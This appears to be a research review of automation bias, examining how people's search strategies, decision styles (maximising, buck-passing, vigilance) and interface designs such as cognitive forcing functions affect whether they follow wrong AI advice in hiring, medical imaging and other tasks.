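The experiment was too small to show whether the extra checking helped. If the correlation between opening detailed pages and choosing well were entirely causal, the extra pages the warned group opened should have added about 0.25 suitable applicants for the marketing post and 0.14 for the facility post. The actual differences were +0.29 and −0.07, each with a standard error of about 0.2, so the results are compatible with either a full causal effect or none.

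The same caution applies to the finding by Malin and colleagues that the instructions did not change the link between even search and selection quality. For the route through page views, they estimated the change at 0.010, with a standard error of 0.245. Since the whole indirect effect was only −0.295, the instructions could have doubled or eliminated it without a detectable difference. In their regression, however, selection quality was 0.054 higher with the warning, about a quarter of an applicant per post. This difference shrank to a non-significant 0.039 when they controlled for the number of page views, as one would expect if the warning worked by making people check more.

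Kupfer and colleagues also compared an overview showing a single percentage for each applicant with one showing the three separate ratings. People who saw the percentage spent less time on the overview (106 seconds against 181 for the marketing post, and 63 against 106 for the facility post). They checked the applicants' pages about as much as the others did and selected about as many suitable applicants (4.17 against 4.28, and 4.26 against 4.43). These results do not support the recommendation in the paper's abstract to use less aggregated data to reduce automation bias.

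The task was easy, which left little room for any instruction or display to help. Choosing at random would produce 2.5 suitable applicants on average, and every group scored above 4. The analyses also exclude some of the people most likely to follow a ranking blindly. Kupfer and colleagues removed four participants who were unusually fast in both tasks, and Malin and colleagues excluded the 31 records without any detailed search from their regressions.

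It isn't clear how far the results apply to professionals. Malin and colleagues expect experienced recruiters to be more susceptible to status quo bias than these students, while Kupfer and colleagues expect them to rely on the system less. One way to settle such questions is to repeat the same experiment with both groups. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* does this for personnel selection, with students and employees in human resources.

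### Which way the influence runs

The simplest alternative explanation for the uneven search is that the ranking caused it. In a field experiment on films, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommending a film made people more likely to visit its page or watch its trailer, by 1.1 or 4.1 percentage points depending on the comparison. Showing people the film without recommending it had no such effect. If a ranking of applicants works similarly, a person who would search evenly through an unranked pile may search unevenly through a ranked one, and the Graz method would classify them as non-compensatory because of the AI.

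Some systems are designed to produce this effect. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a CV sorter for academic hiring that proposes a reading order. The committee still reads every file but starts with the promising ones. Without such a system, files are usually ordered alphabetically or by time of submission, and readers are tired when they reach the last ones, however good those are. Malin and colleagues recommend presenting applicants unranked or in random order to encourage even search, but they tested neither, and people may search an unranked list unevenly too, because it still has a top and a bottom. To find out how much of the unevenness came from the AI, they would have needed a comparison group that saw the same files in an order they knew was arbitrary.

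*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a hiring experiment that included a baseline without advice. Participants picked three of five candidates in each of four trials, and the AI gave no recommendation in the first. Adding a click log to this design could show whether people who search evenly on their own continue to do so once a recommendation appears.

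Preferences can also make search uneven. *Information search in everyday decisions* (Scharf, Wiegelmann and Bröder, 2019) examined the attraction search effect, a tendency to look up more about the option that is already ahead, which earlier researchers had found in a simplified stock-market game. The effect complicates the Graz interpretation because a compensatory model predicts it. The model extends parallel constraint satisfaction, the theory of fast weighing, to information search. It predicts that a person who weighs everything they have seen so far will still tend to look next at the leading option. A high rating in the overview is enough to put an applicant ahead, so weighing can itself produce uneven search.

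Motivation or a good understanding of the job requirements could also explain the link between even search and good choices, since either may lead people to open more files and judge them better. Kupfer and colleagues' comparisons between instruction groups held after they adjusted for conscientiousness and interest in technology. But they did not make the same adjustment to the correlations between checking and good choices, and they did not measure how well people could judge applicants without an AI.

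Good judgement may also lead to an even search. Suppose a participant opens the top-ranked applicant's pages and notices that an essential requirement is missing. They would then have a reason to distrust the rest of the ranking and check everyone else, so their record would be even because they caught the error. Someone who missed it would continue down the list and stop early. The Graz logs contain the order and time of every view, so the researchers could check whether people searched more evenly after opening a misranked applicant's pages, but neither paper reports this.

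### Looking at the evidence under wrong advice

Newer research supports the idea that advice affects how people search. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eyes of 56 people with clinical training who judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 images and wrong for six. Half the participants could open an evidence card that suggested where on the X-ray to look.

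People looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong. In those cases, they switched 6.0 times per image without the card and 8.5 times with it, and looked at the X-ray for 4.3 and 5.1 seconds respectively. The same people searched more thoroughly in some cases than in others, so it is risky to infer a habitual strategy from how they search when they have AI advice.

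Han and colleagues also recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card before they answered. The published percentages, and what remains when they are subtracted from the totals, give this breakdown for wrong advice:

| Response to wrong advice | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted it after a check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
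| Rejected it after a check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected it without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

In about a quarter of the commission errors, participants checked the evidence and still accepted the wrong advice, like the Berlin students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Many other participants rejected wrong advice without any recorded check, presumably because they could see enough of the X-ray without zooming in, and a log of clicks would not show that they had looked.

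The extra looking may have been a response to harder images rather than to the AI's errors. The same six images carried the wrong advice for every participant, and the researchers had only a rough measure of difficulty to correct for this. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In that study, people saw geometric shapes with correct and incorrect classifications that supposedly came from an AI. Shapes that were hard to classify attracted a larger share of attention, but incorrect classifications did not attract more than correct ones.

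*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking clicks on sources when people use language models, because high reliance with little verification may indicate over-reliance that the usual measures miss. However, a high click count does not prove that people checked the sources carefully. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, also cautions against treating gaze as "a direct readout of the mind".

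Other recent studies record behaviour beside an AI but address different questions. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) uses eye-tracking to examine how expertise affects attention under guidance from a language model. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* followed three radiologists as they read X-rays with simulated computer marks, but did not evaluate their behaviour when the marks were false. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender fairness of results from real recruitment, in which recruiters could look through a list of AI recommendations or skip it and search the database themselves. Because the recruiters chose whether to look at the list, those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

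Asking people to judge first would keep the advice from steering their initial search. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less susceptible to misleading advice if they had made their own judgement before seeing it. The paper suggests that early advice can direct attention to particular cues and so change how people see the problem. No published study appears to have classified people's strategies before they saw any advice and then tracked what they looked up and accepted once an AI gave them wrong advice.

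## Questionnaire studies of maximisers, deferrers and careful checkers

Questionnaires can classify people by decision style before they see any advice, which the Graz click logs could not do. But researchers have mostly used them to find out who wants an algorithm's help, and rarely who follows its advice when that advice is wrong. Studies of maximisers have had conflicting results. In the one large study that included wrong answers from an AI, people who like to leave decisions to others asked for the AI's answers somewhat more often, but they were not clearly more likely to end up with its mistakes.

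### Individual differences in research on automation bias

The broadest recent review of automation bias, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), barely covers decision styles. It includes 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and the most common measure was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. The individual differences it reports mainly concern expertise, familiarity with AI and, in one experiment, need for cognition.

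Expertise is the best-supported protection against automation bias, but a limited one. Among 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% for the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced.

The evidence on familiarity comes largely from one experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, whose 9,000 participants make up nearly half of the review's total. People who knew little about AI tended to avoid its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. Testing only for a straight-line relationship between knowledge and reliance could easily miss this pattern, and the same may be true of decision styles.

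Even the general tendency to trust, a trait closely related to reliance, gives mixed results. In a study of 223 dermatologists, those who were more trusting in general over-relied more, because this tendency raised their trust in the particular system. In a study of 319 people playing a financial cooperation game, more trusting people followed the advice less.

None of these findings concerns how people weigh attributes or when they stop searching. This is partly because Romeo and Conti searched for studies mentioning professionals and excluded conference papers, along with studies of AI acceptance that didn't address automation bias. Research on maximisers consists largely of consumer studies of acceptance, some of them conference papers. So its absence from the review doesn't mean that researchers tested whether decision style affects automation bias and found no effect.

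### Maximisers and recommendations

In *Maximizers’ Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options*, Kim (2023) argued that maximisers, people who always want the best option, resent an algorithm that seems to choose for them, even though it can compare thousands of options. Kim's explanation was that maximisers see their choices as part of who they are. Psychologists use the term reactance for this kind of irritation at a threat to one's freedom.

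Kim first surveyed 151 people online. They rated statements about always trying to choose the best (maximising) and about feeling restricted by algorithms' recommendations (reactance). They then placed themselves on a scale from leaving a choice entirely to an AI (1) to making it entirely themselves (7). Maximisers reported more reactance, but the correlation was only 0.26, so maximising accounted for about 7% of the variation in reactance.

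Kim concludes that this reactance makes maximisers less willing to use algorithms, but the results only partly support this. Each extra point of maximising went with 0.37 points more reactance, and each point of reactance went with a 0.36-point shift towards choosing for oneself. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.13 towards choosing for oneself (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). With reactance held constant, however, each point of maximising went with a shift of 0.14 towards the AI (interval from 0.34 towards the AI to 0.06 away from it). These two effects almost cancel out, so although maximisers resented recommendations more, overall they were no keener than anyone else to choose for themselves.

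In Kim's second study, 100 people imagined visiting an online cheese shop with ten cheeses. Kim randomly assigned some to look for a cheese they would really like, so that choosing was itself the goal, and the others to gather information about cheeses. Everyone then read that the site offered personalised AI recommendations and rated how likely they were to use them.

Among people choosing for pleasure, reactance rose by 0.40 points for each point of maximising (interval 0.06 to 0.74). Among those gathering information, the relationship was not significant (−0.17, interval −0.61 to 0.27). The difference between the two groups was only just significant. The effects on willingness to use the AI were again in opposite directions. In the group choosing for pleasure, reactance lowered the stated likelihood of using it by 0.24 for each point of maximising, while the rest of the relationship raised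 it by 0.36. Overall, maximisers in this group were, if anything, slightly more inclined to use the recommendations.

No participant in either study saw a recommendation, right or wrong. Kim measured attitudes towards taking advice, not automation bias.

Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018), in *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, recorded how people used an actual list of recommendations. Participants chose a hotel for each of three fictional travellers. An algorithm ranked the hotels using past guests' ratings, and the screen showed the top ten, with up to 40 available on request. Participants could also open details about each hotel and an explanation, such as a list of its pros and cons. Afterwards they filled in Schwartz and colleagues' Maximization Scale, and the researchers split them at the median score into maximisers and satisficers.

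The researchers expected maximisers to search longer and further down the list, as earlier psychological research suggested. They found no significant difference on any measure:

| Average per hotel choice | Satisficers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken, in minutes | 5.57 | 4.87 |
| Requests for hotel details | 7.50 | 6.13 |
| Requests for further recommendations | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Explanations opened | 8.59 | 10.51 |
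| Position of the chosen hotel in the list | 6.31 | 6.01 |

About a quarter of all participants chose the hotel at the top of the list. Jugovac and colleagues suggest that recommendations may make maximisers behave like satisficers, perhaps because they trust the ranking and assume that no hotel further down is better. But every participant had a ranked list, so the study could not show that these maximisers would have searched more without one.

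The study was also small. Of 243 participants, 109 finished, and the researchers excluded 19 of those for being too fast or too slow. That left about 45 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations but not a smaller one. The people excluded for being too fast took less than a minute over a choice, and some of them may have simply accepted the first hotel.

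No hotel was objectively best, so choosing the first one was not an error. The study shows how readily people accepted the recommendations, but it can't show whether maximisers were better at resisting bad ones.

In *Embracing AI Advisors for Making (Complex) Financial Decisions*, Silber, Hoffmann and Belli used an experimental prompt to encourage a maximising style, then measured people's willingness to use an AI adviser for a retirement portfolio. Maximising made algorithms seem more effective, which reduced people's aversion to them and increased their willingness to use the adviser.

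Rohden and Espartel (2023), in *Consumer reactions to recommendation agents*, found in two experiments that satisficers felt more uncertain about decisions they made with the help of a recommendation system. Maximisers could also react negatively if they were strongly averse to risk. Measures of willingness and perceived uncertainty do not show whether anyone followed a wrong recommendation.

### Why the results may differ

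The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters:

| Study | Choice | How maximising was identified | Outcome | Result for maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, first study | Consumer choices in general | Questionnaire | Stated preference | More reactance, but almost no overall difference in preference |
| Kim, second study | Cheese | Questionnaire | Stated likelihood of use | More reactance when choosing for pleasure |
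| Jugovac and colleagues | Hotel for someone else | Questionnaire | Recorded behaviour | No significant difference |
| Silber and colleagues | Retirement portfolio | Experimental prompt | Stated willingness | More willing to use an AI |
| Rohden and Espartel | Consumer purchases | Maximising tendency | Perceived uncertainty | Less uncertain than satisficers, with a possible negative reaction if risk-averse |

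The kind of choice could explain a good deal. People choose cheese by taste, and many would enjoy choosing it, whereas a retirement portfolio has a financial goal, and few would feel that an adviser had made the choice less enjoyable. Kim cites earlier findings that people trust algorithms more for tasks they consider measurable, such as predicting share prices, and accept recommendations more readily for practical products than for pleasurable ones. The hotel task also fits this pattern, since finding a room for a stranger gives people little chance to express their own tastes.

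However, Kim's second study is only a partial test of this explanation, because the comparison group was learning about cheeses rather than making a choice that served a further goal. A closer test would have had people choose a cheese for a dinner guest or a portfolio for their own retirement.

Kim's figures also suggest how maximising could have opposite effects in different studies. It may make people resent an algorithm for taking over the choice but also value it as a way of finding the best option. These two effects roughly offset each other when people were choosing a cheese. People choosing a portfolio may feel little resentment, which would leave mainly the belief that the algorithm is effective, as Silber and colleagues found. This is an inference from separate studies with different measures. To test it, researchers would have to measure both resentment and perceived effectiveness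 in the same people across both kinds of choice.

Priming a decision style is also different from measuring a trait. A prompt to look for the best option changes what someone is trying to do at that moment. People who score high on a questionnaire may also differ from low scorers in other ways, such as their age, their education or a tendency to regret decisions. Random assignment removes those differences, so the portfolio experiment provides better evidence about the effect of trying to maximise, though less about how habitual maximisers behave unprompted.

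Even the two questionnaire studies that gave clear figures may have identified different kinds of people. Kim used a seven-item scale with statements about always trying to choose the best, while Jugovac and colleagues used Schwartz's scale, which also covers how much people search for alternatives and how hard they find it to decide.

People's opinions of advice can be a poor guide to how they use it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality, yet still relied on it. In the hotel study, participants rated the lists of pros and cons as more useful than the other explanations, but didn't open them significantly more often. The reactance that Kim measured might therefore have little effect on whether people follow a recommendation when they see one.

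### Wanting the best and thinking carefully

In three online studies in the second essay of Pande's thesis, people who scored higher for maximising on Schwartz's scale made several well-known errors of judgement more often. This is a reason not to assume that maximisers weigh all the evidence.

In the first study, of 346 people, maximisers said they liked analytical thinking slightly less (a correlation of −0.17). In the second, 538 people answered four classic problems. For one, they judged whether they were more likely to draw a red marble from an urn with 100 red marbles out of 1,000 or from an urn with 1 out of 10, or whether it made no difference. The chances are the same, but many people prefer the urn with more red marbles. The other problems tested whether people thought a fair coin was due to land heads after three tails, expected a player's streak to continue, or preferred variety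 that brought no benefit.

Most answers (77.5%) were biased. Each extra point on the seven-point maximising scale multiplied the odds of bias by 1.21 (interval 1.08 to 1.33), which would raise a 77.5% chance of a biased answer to about 80.6%.

For the third study, with 259 people, Pande changed two of the problems so that the biased answer was plainly worse. The larger urn now had 99 red marbles out of 1,000, a 9.9% chance of drawing red, against 10% for the smaller urn. Each extra point on the maximising scale multiplied the odds of choosing the larger urn by 1.56 and roughly doubled the odds of preferring a varied option that was worse than the alternative. The effect across all four problems was also large (an odds ratio of 1.69), but that figure is harder to interpret because the coin and streak problems no longer offered a correct answer, so people had to pick one side even if they knew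 neither was right.

Pande proposes that maximisers consider so many options that they end up comparing them on whatever is easiest to compare. Someone who counts only the red marbles is deciding on a single cue, as in a non-compensatory strategy. The errors fit this account, but Pande neither traced how people searched nor classified their strategies.

Inattention may also partly explain the results. In the third study, 51% chose the worse urn, about what random clicking would produce. If careless respondents also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, they will look like maximisers who make many errors. Pande included an attention check, but only one person failed it.

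Liking analytical thinking had the opposite effect to maximising, although both questionnaires might seem to identify careful people. Each additional point on the analytical thinking scale multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 0.84 in the second study and 0.67 in the third.

Maximisers sometimes choose well. Pande discusses a study by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz in which graduates who maximised in their job search obtained salaries 20% higher than satisficers, but were less satisfied. Pande suspects that they did well partly because salaries are easy to compare, possibly at the expense of other things that matter in a job. On this view, a maximiser's result depends on whether the cue that is easiest to compare is a good one.

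This could matter for automated advice, because an AI's ranking or percentage match is among the easiest cues to compare. A maximiser with a long list of applicants might well fall back on the AI's score. Pande also cites earlier research by Parker and colleagues in which maximisers tended to depend more on other people to make decisions. But none of Pande's participants received advice from a machine, so it is still a guess that maximisers would be quicker to follow a wrong score.

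### Who asks for the AI's answer

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured people's decision styles and recorded how they used an AI that was sometimes wrong. The figures below are from the version revised in January 2026. The researchers recruited volunteers from 69 countries with the question "What is your decision-making style?" and analysed the results of 810 of them.

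Each participant judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. They could answer straight away or first open a verdict from ChatGPT. If they opened the verdict, they could also open a short explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

The researchers used the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire to measure vigilance, buck-passing (leaving decisions to others) and hypervigilance (deciding in a panic). The estimates below take account of age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinions about AI:

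| One more point of | Opening the verdict | Time from opening the explanation to answering | Self-reported reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck-passing (0 to 12) | Odds 5% higher (p = 0.06) | 0.40 seconds less | Odds of a higher rating up 9% |
| Vigilance (0 to 12) | No significant effect | 0.53 seconds more | No significant effect |
| Hypervigilance (0 to 10) | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

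Before the adjustment for age and the other characteristics, buck-passing had a somewhat larger and statistically significant effect on opening the verdict. People who scored at least one standard deviation below average on buck-passing opened 25% of verdicts, while those who scored at least one standard deviation above average opened 33%. Among the low scorers, 12% said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 20% of the high scorers.

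These differences are small. Participants varied a great deal in how often they opened the verdict, but the three style scores together explained only 0.6% of that variation. Moving from the bottom to the top of the buck-passing scale had about the same estimated effect as rating one's nutrition knowledge as average instead of above average. People who look up an answer because they don't know it are not necessarily avoiding responsibility.

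### What happened when the AI was wrong

Opening the verdict went with slightly better answers when the AI was right and much worse answers when it was wrong:

| Correct answers | Verdict opened | Verdict not opened |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

People who opened a wrong AI verdict agreed with it 77% of the time, since any wrong answer matched the verdict when only two answers were possible. But people who never opened the wrong verdict gave the same wrong answer in 43% of cases, so the AI can't have caused all the errors. It may not have caused the whole 34-percentage-point difference either, because people probably opened the verdict more often when they were unsure.

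The statements with wrong verdicts were also harder. People who didn't look at the AI's verdict were right on 57% of them, compared with 84% of the statements with correct verdicts. A few of the official answers are also debatable. For example, the study counted it as a fact that the day should always start with breakfast, so a participant who agreed with the AI that this was a myth was marked wrong.

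On statements where the AI was wrong, high buck-passers were not significantly less accurate than low buck-passers (45% against 49% correct). These percentages must include statements for which people never opened the AI's verdict, since accuracy after opening a wrong verdict was only 23% on average.

The published counts make it possible to separate asking for advice from accepting it. High buck-passers opened 34% of the wrong verdicts, and low buck-passers opened 27%. If both groups had then answered with the average accuracy in the table, the difference in opening alone would have produced an accuracy gap of 2.3 points, more than half of the observed 4. Chance could easily account for the rest. There is little sign that high buck-passers were more likely to accept a wrong verdict once they had opened it.

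High buck-passers ask more often, so even with the same 77% rate of agreement, they would open and follow about 26 of every 100 wrong verdicts, compared with about 21 for low buck-passers. They would also see more of the right verdicts.

Whether it helps to ask the AI depends on how accurate it is. In this study, people were right about 62% of the time when they opened the AI's verdict and 73% when they did not. But ChatGPT's original answers, from July 2023, were right for 27 of the 30 statements in the full set, and the researchers reversed six of the correct ones to get more errors. If 90% of the verdicts had been right and the percentages in the table had stayed the same, people would have been right 83% of the time after opening the verdict and 81% without it. A habit of deferring could therefore be a modest advantage with an AI that accurate.

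In their introduction, Mei and colleagues describe buck-passers as more susceptible to misinformation from an AI. When discussing the study's limitations, they are more cautious and leave open whether buck-passers over-rely on AI or only consult it more. The results support the more cautious position.

### Reading longer is not verification

Vigilant participants spent longer with the explanations, which might suggest that they were checking the AI's work. The difference was modest, with people one standard deviation above average in vigilance taking about 2.4 seconds longer than people one standard deviation below, compared with an average time of 14 seconds. The measure also includes the time participants spent thinking about their answer.

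The explanation came from the same source as the verdict, and participants had no independent information to check it against. The researchers had reversed six of the verdicts, and for these they asked ChatGPT for arguments that people would use to support the false answer. Reading such an explanation closely might help someone spot a weak argument, but it might also persuade them. A recruiter would be in a similar position if they studied an AI's reasons for ranking a candidate first without opening the candidate's file.

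The vigilance scale doesn't identify people who use compensatory strategies either. Its statements are about considering all the alternatives, finding out their disadvantages and collecting a lot of information. Someone could agree with all of them and still base their decisions on one cue. Most participants also saw themselves as careful, with an average score of 9.4 out of 12, which makes it harder to distinguish careful people from careless ones.

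Across all ten statements, vigilance had no detectable effect on accuracy. Each extra point of vigilance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.99 (interval 0.96 to 1.02). But this figure combines statements where the advice was right with statements where it was wrong. If vigilant people rejected more of both kinds of advice, the two effects could cancel out, so the result does not rule out that vigilant people resist wrong advice better.

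Mei and colleagues have published their data, which would allow a more direct test. Participants opened a wrong verdict about 1,000 times and rejected it roughly 230 times. Researchers could check whether vigilant people account for more than their share of these rejections, and whether they also rejected more of the right verdicts. The comparison would be fairly clean because vigilance had no significant effect on how often people opened a verdict.

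## Fitting decision support to the user's style

Fitting decision support to a person's style makes sense only if different designs work better for different styles. Researchers have found several designs that help some people more than others, but that isn't enough to justify fitting the design to the person. Nobody appears to have shown that people who weigh all the evidence and people who decide on one cue need different support when an AI advises them.

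### When fitting is worthwhile

Suppose a company can present an AI's recommendations to its recruiters in two ways, support A and support B. It tries both on recruiters who weigh all the evidence and on recruiters who decide on one cue, and counts correct decisions over a realistic mix of right and wrong recommendations. The invented figures below show how this might turn out at two companies:

| Correct decisions | Company 1, support A | Company 1, support B | Company 2, support A | Company 2, support B |
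|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who weigh everything | 84% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Recruiters who use one cue | 70% | 78% | 72% | 80% |

At Company 1, support B improves results by 8 points for one-cue recruiters and 6 points for weighers, so the company can give it to everyone without finding out anyone's style. At Company 2, weighers do better with A and one-cue recruiters do better with B, which statisticians call a crossover interaction. If the two groups are the same size, recruiters there make 82% of decisions correctly when everyone gets B, and 85% when each recruiter gets the support that fits their style.

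Even with a crossover, fitting support to each user's style may not improve accuracy. If only one recruiter in seven relies on a single cue, as among the Dutch loan officers, Company 2 gets 87.4% correct by giving everyone A and 88.6% by fitting perfectly. But if its test of style misclassifies a fifth of each group, fitting gets only 87.3% correct, slightly less than giving everyone A.

### Style and prescribed rules

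In *Compatibility effects in the prescriptive application of psychological heuristics*, Pande, Papamichail and Kawalek (2021) tested whether people are better at carrying out rules that match their style. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study in Pande's thesis. Forty-eight people recruited online each made 16 choices between DVD players, using a rule the researchers gave them. Two of the rules were compensatory (adding up unweighted ratings and counting good features) and two were non-compensatory (elimination by aspects and satisficing). A choice counted as an error if it differed from the one the rule prescribed.

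The researchers measured style with Zakay's Compensatory Style Questionnaire. To measure inhibitory control, the ability to ignore distracting information, they showed people a row of seven arrows and had them press a key for the direction of the middle one. People who slowed down less when the surrounding arrows pointed the other way had better inhibitory control.

A compensatory style helped people carry out compensatory rules, as Pande expected, but it helped about as much with non-compensatory rules. In the statistical model, each one-unit increase in compensatory style multiplied the odds of an error by 0.41 for compensatory rules and by about 0.44 for non-compensatory rules. The ratio between these effects was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.63). The study therefore found no sign that matching the rule to the style mattered, although 48 people are too few to rule out a moderate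 effect.

The wording of the questionnaire may explain why a high score helped with every rule. Some of its 40 statements are about letting advantages offset disadvantages, but others are about deliberating at length, putting in effort and collecting all the information. A diligent person would agree with the second kind and also follow the researchers' instructions carefully. Pande likewise suggests the score may reflect general decision-making ability.

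Inhibitory control helped only with the non-compensatory rules, which require people to ignore information in front of them. A person one standard deviation worse at ignoring the arrows had about 1.6 times the odds of an error with these rules, and no significant difference with the compensatory ones. (Pande gives 1.75, which is the size of this effect relative to the one for compensatory rules.)

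The size of the table also affected which rules were easier to follow. The model's coefficients imply these error rates for a person with average style and inhibitory control:

| Players and attributes in the table | Compensatory rules | Non-compensatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 5 attributes | 10% | 15% |
| 3 players, 9 attributes | 20% | 8% |
| 5 players, 5 attributes | 27% | 24% |
| 5 players, 9 attributes | 49% | 15% |

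Pande and colleagues conclude that people perform better when the person, the rule and the task are aligned. Their results support this for the task and for inhibitory control, but not for style. In tables of five players and five attributes, the coefficients imply that the better type of rule depends on a person's inhibitory control. People one standard deviation better than average at inhibitory control would have error rates of 29% with compensatory rules and 16% with non-compensatory ones, while people one standard deviation worse would have error rates of 25% and 33%. With nine attributes, both groups would do better with non-compensatory rules. These estimates come from a small sample, but they suggest that a designer would learn more from the number of attributes and a test of attention than from a questionnaire about style.

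The participants received no AI advice. Also, following a rule accurately does not protect anyone from wrong advice if the rule puts the AI's ranking first.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice might help users of any decision style. Researchers call these interfaces cognitive forcing functions, by analogy with the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that doctors use to interrupt snap judgements.

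*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The forcing designs made people either answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

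| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have relied less on correct advice. Judging from the figures, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately.

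Buçinca and colleagues then compared people high and low in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The share of fully correct answers, which also required the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the rise among low scorers was not significant.

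A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not establish the researchers' conclusion that high scorers benefited more. For fully correct answers, the gains differ by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 4, so chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, as at Company 1, but over all the meals, forcing had no significant effect on either group's accuracy.

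Later studies have also found that people who enjoy thinking gain more. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts, with suggestions from an AI. Partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with the baseline, though full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. A larger experiment on scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers found a similar effect, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

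Forcing designs don't have to burden the user. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who examined the assumptions behind an AI's writing plan relied on it less without reporting more mental effort. The paper suggests tailoring forcing designs to people's cognitive profiles, but did not test this.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to fitting support to the person. They recorded how 142 people prescribed exercise with different kinds of help, then used the data to train a program that chose the kind of help for each question. The four options included advice on demand and an explanation without a recommendation. The program's inputs included the person's need for cognition and how uncertain the AI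 was.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy helped people with both high and low need for cognition make more accurate decisions than other kinds of support did. This is good evidence for adaptive support, but the improvement may have come from responding to the AI's uncertainty rather than to the person's need for cognition. To find out, researchers would have to compare the program with an otherwise identical one that ignored this trait.

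People low in need for cognition rarely asked for advice when they had to request it, so an on-demand design may leave them without help that others get. This could produce a crossover, in which high scorers do better with advice on demand and low scorers do better with advice shown immediately.

### Advice after a first judgement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested whether the timing of advice affects over-reliance. Participants in three experiments (80, 77 and 86 people) decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's predictions were right for 92.5% of the pairs.

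In the first experiment, people saw the AI's prediction with the photographs for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They requested it for only 26.5% of the pairs in that second half, and they tended to follow the advice they requested. When the AI was right, they were less accurate if they had to request its prediction than if it was shown automatically, because they often didn't look at it. When the AI was wrong, they were slightly more accurate if they had to request the prediction, but not significantly so. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

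In the second experiment, people saw the AI's prediction for every pair. A face-similarity score appeared automatically with half the pairs, and people had to ask for it with the rest. They asked in 12.6% of cases, and when they did, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. People probably asked for the score when they already doubted the prediction. Again, overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

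In the third experiment, each person judged one block of pairs without advice, one with the AI's prediction shown immediately, and one in which they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The published percentages give this breakdown per 1,000 decisions:

| Final answer | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after a contradiction |
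|---|---|---|
| Wrong, after seeing and accepting wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong, matching a wrong prediction they never saw | n/a | 19 |
| Wrong, after seeing and rejecting right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Right | 923 | 932 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. People often rejected advice that contradicted their first answer. They kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 41% of cases, and a right answer despite wrong advice in 84%.

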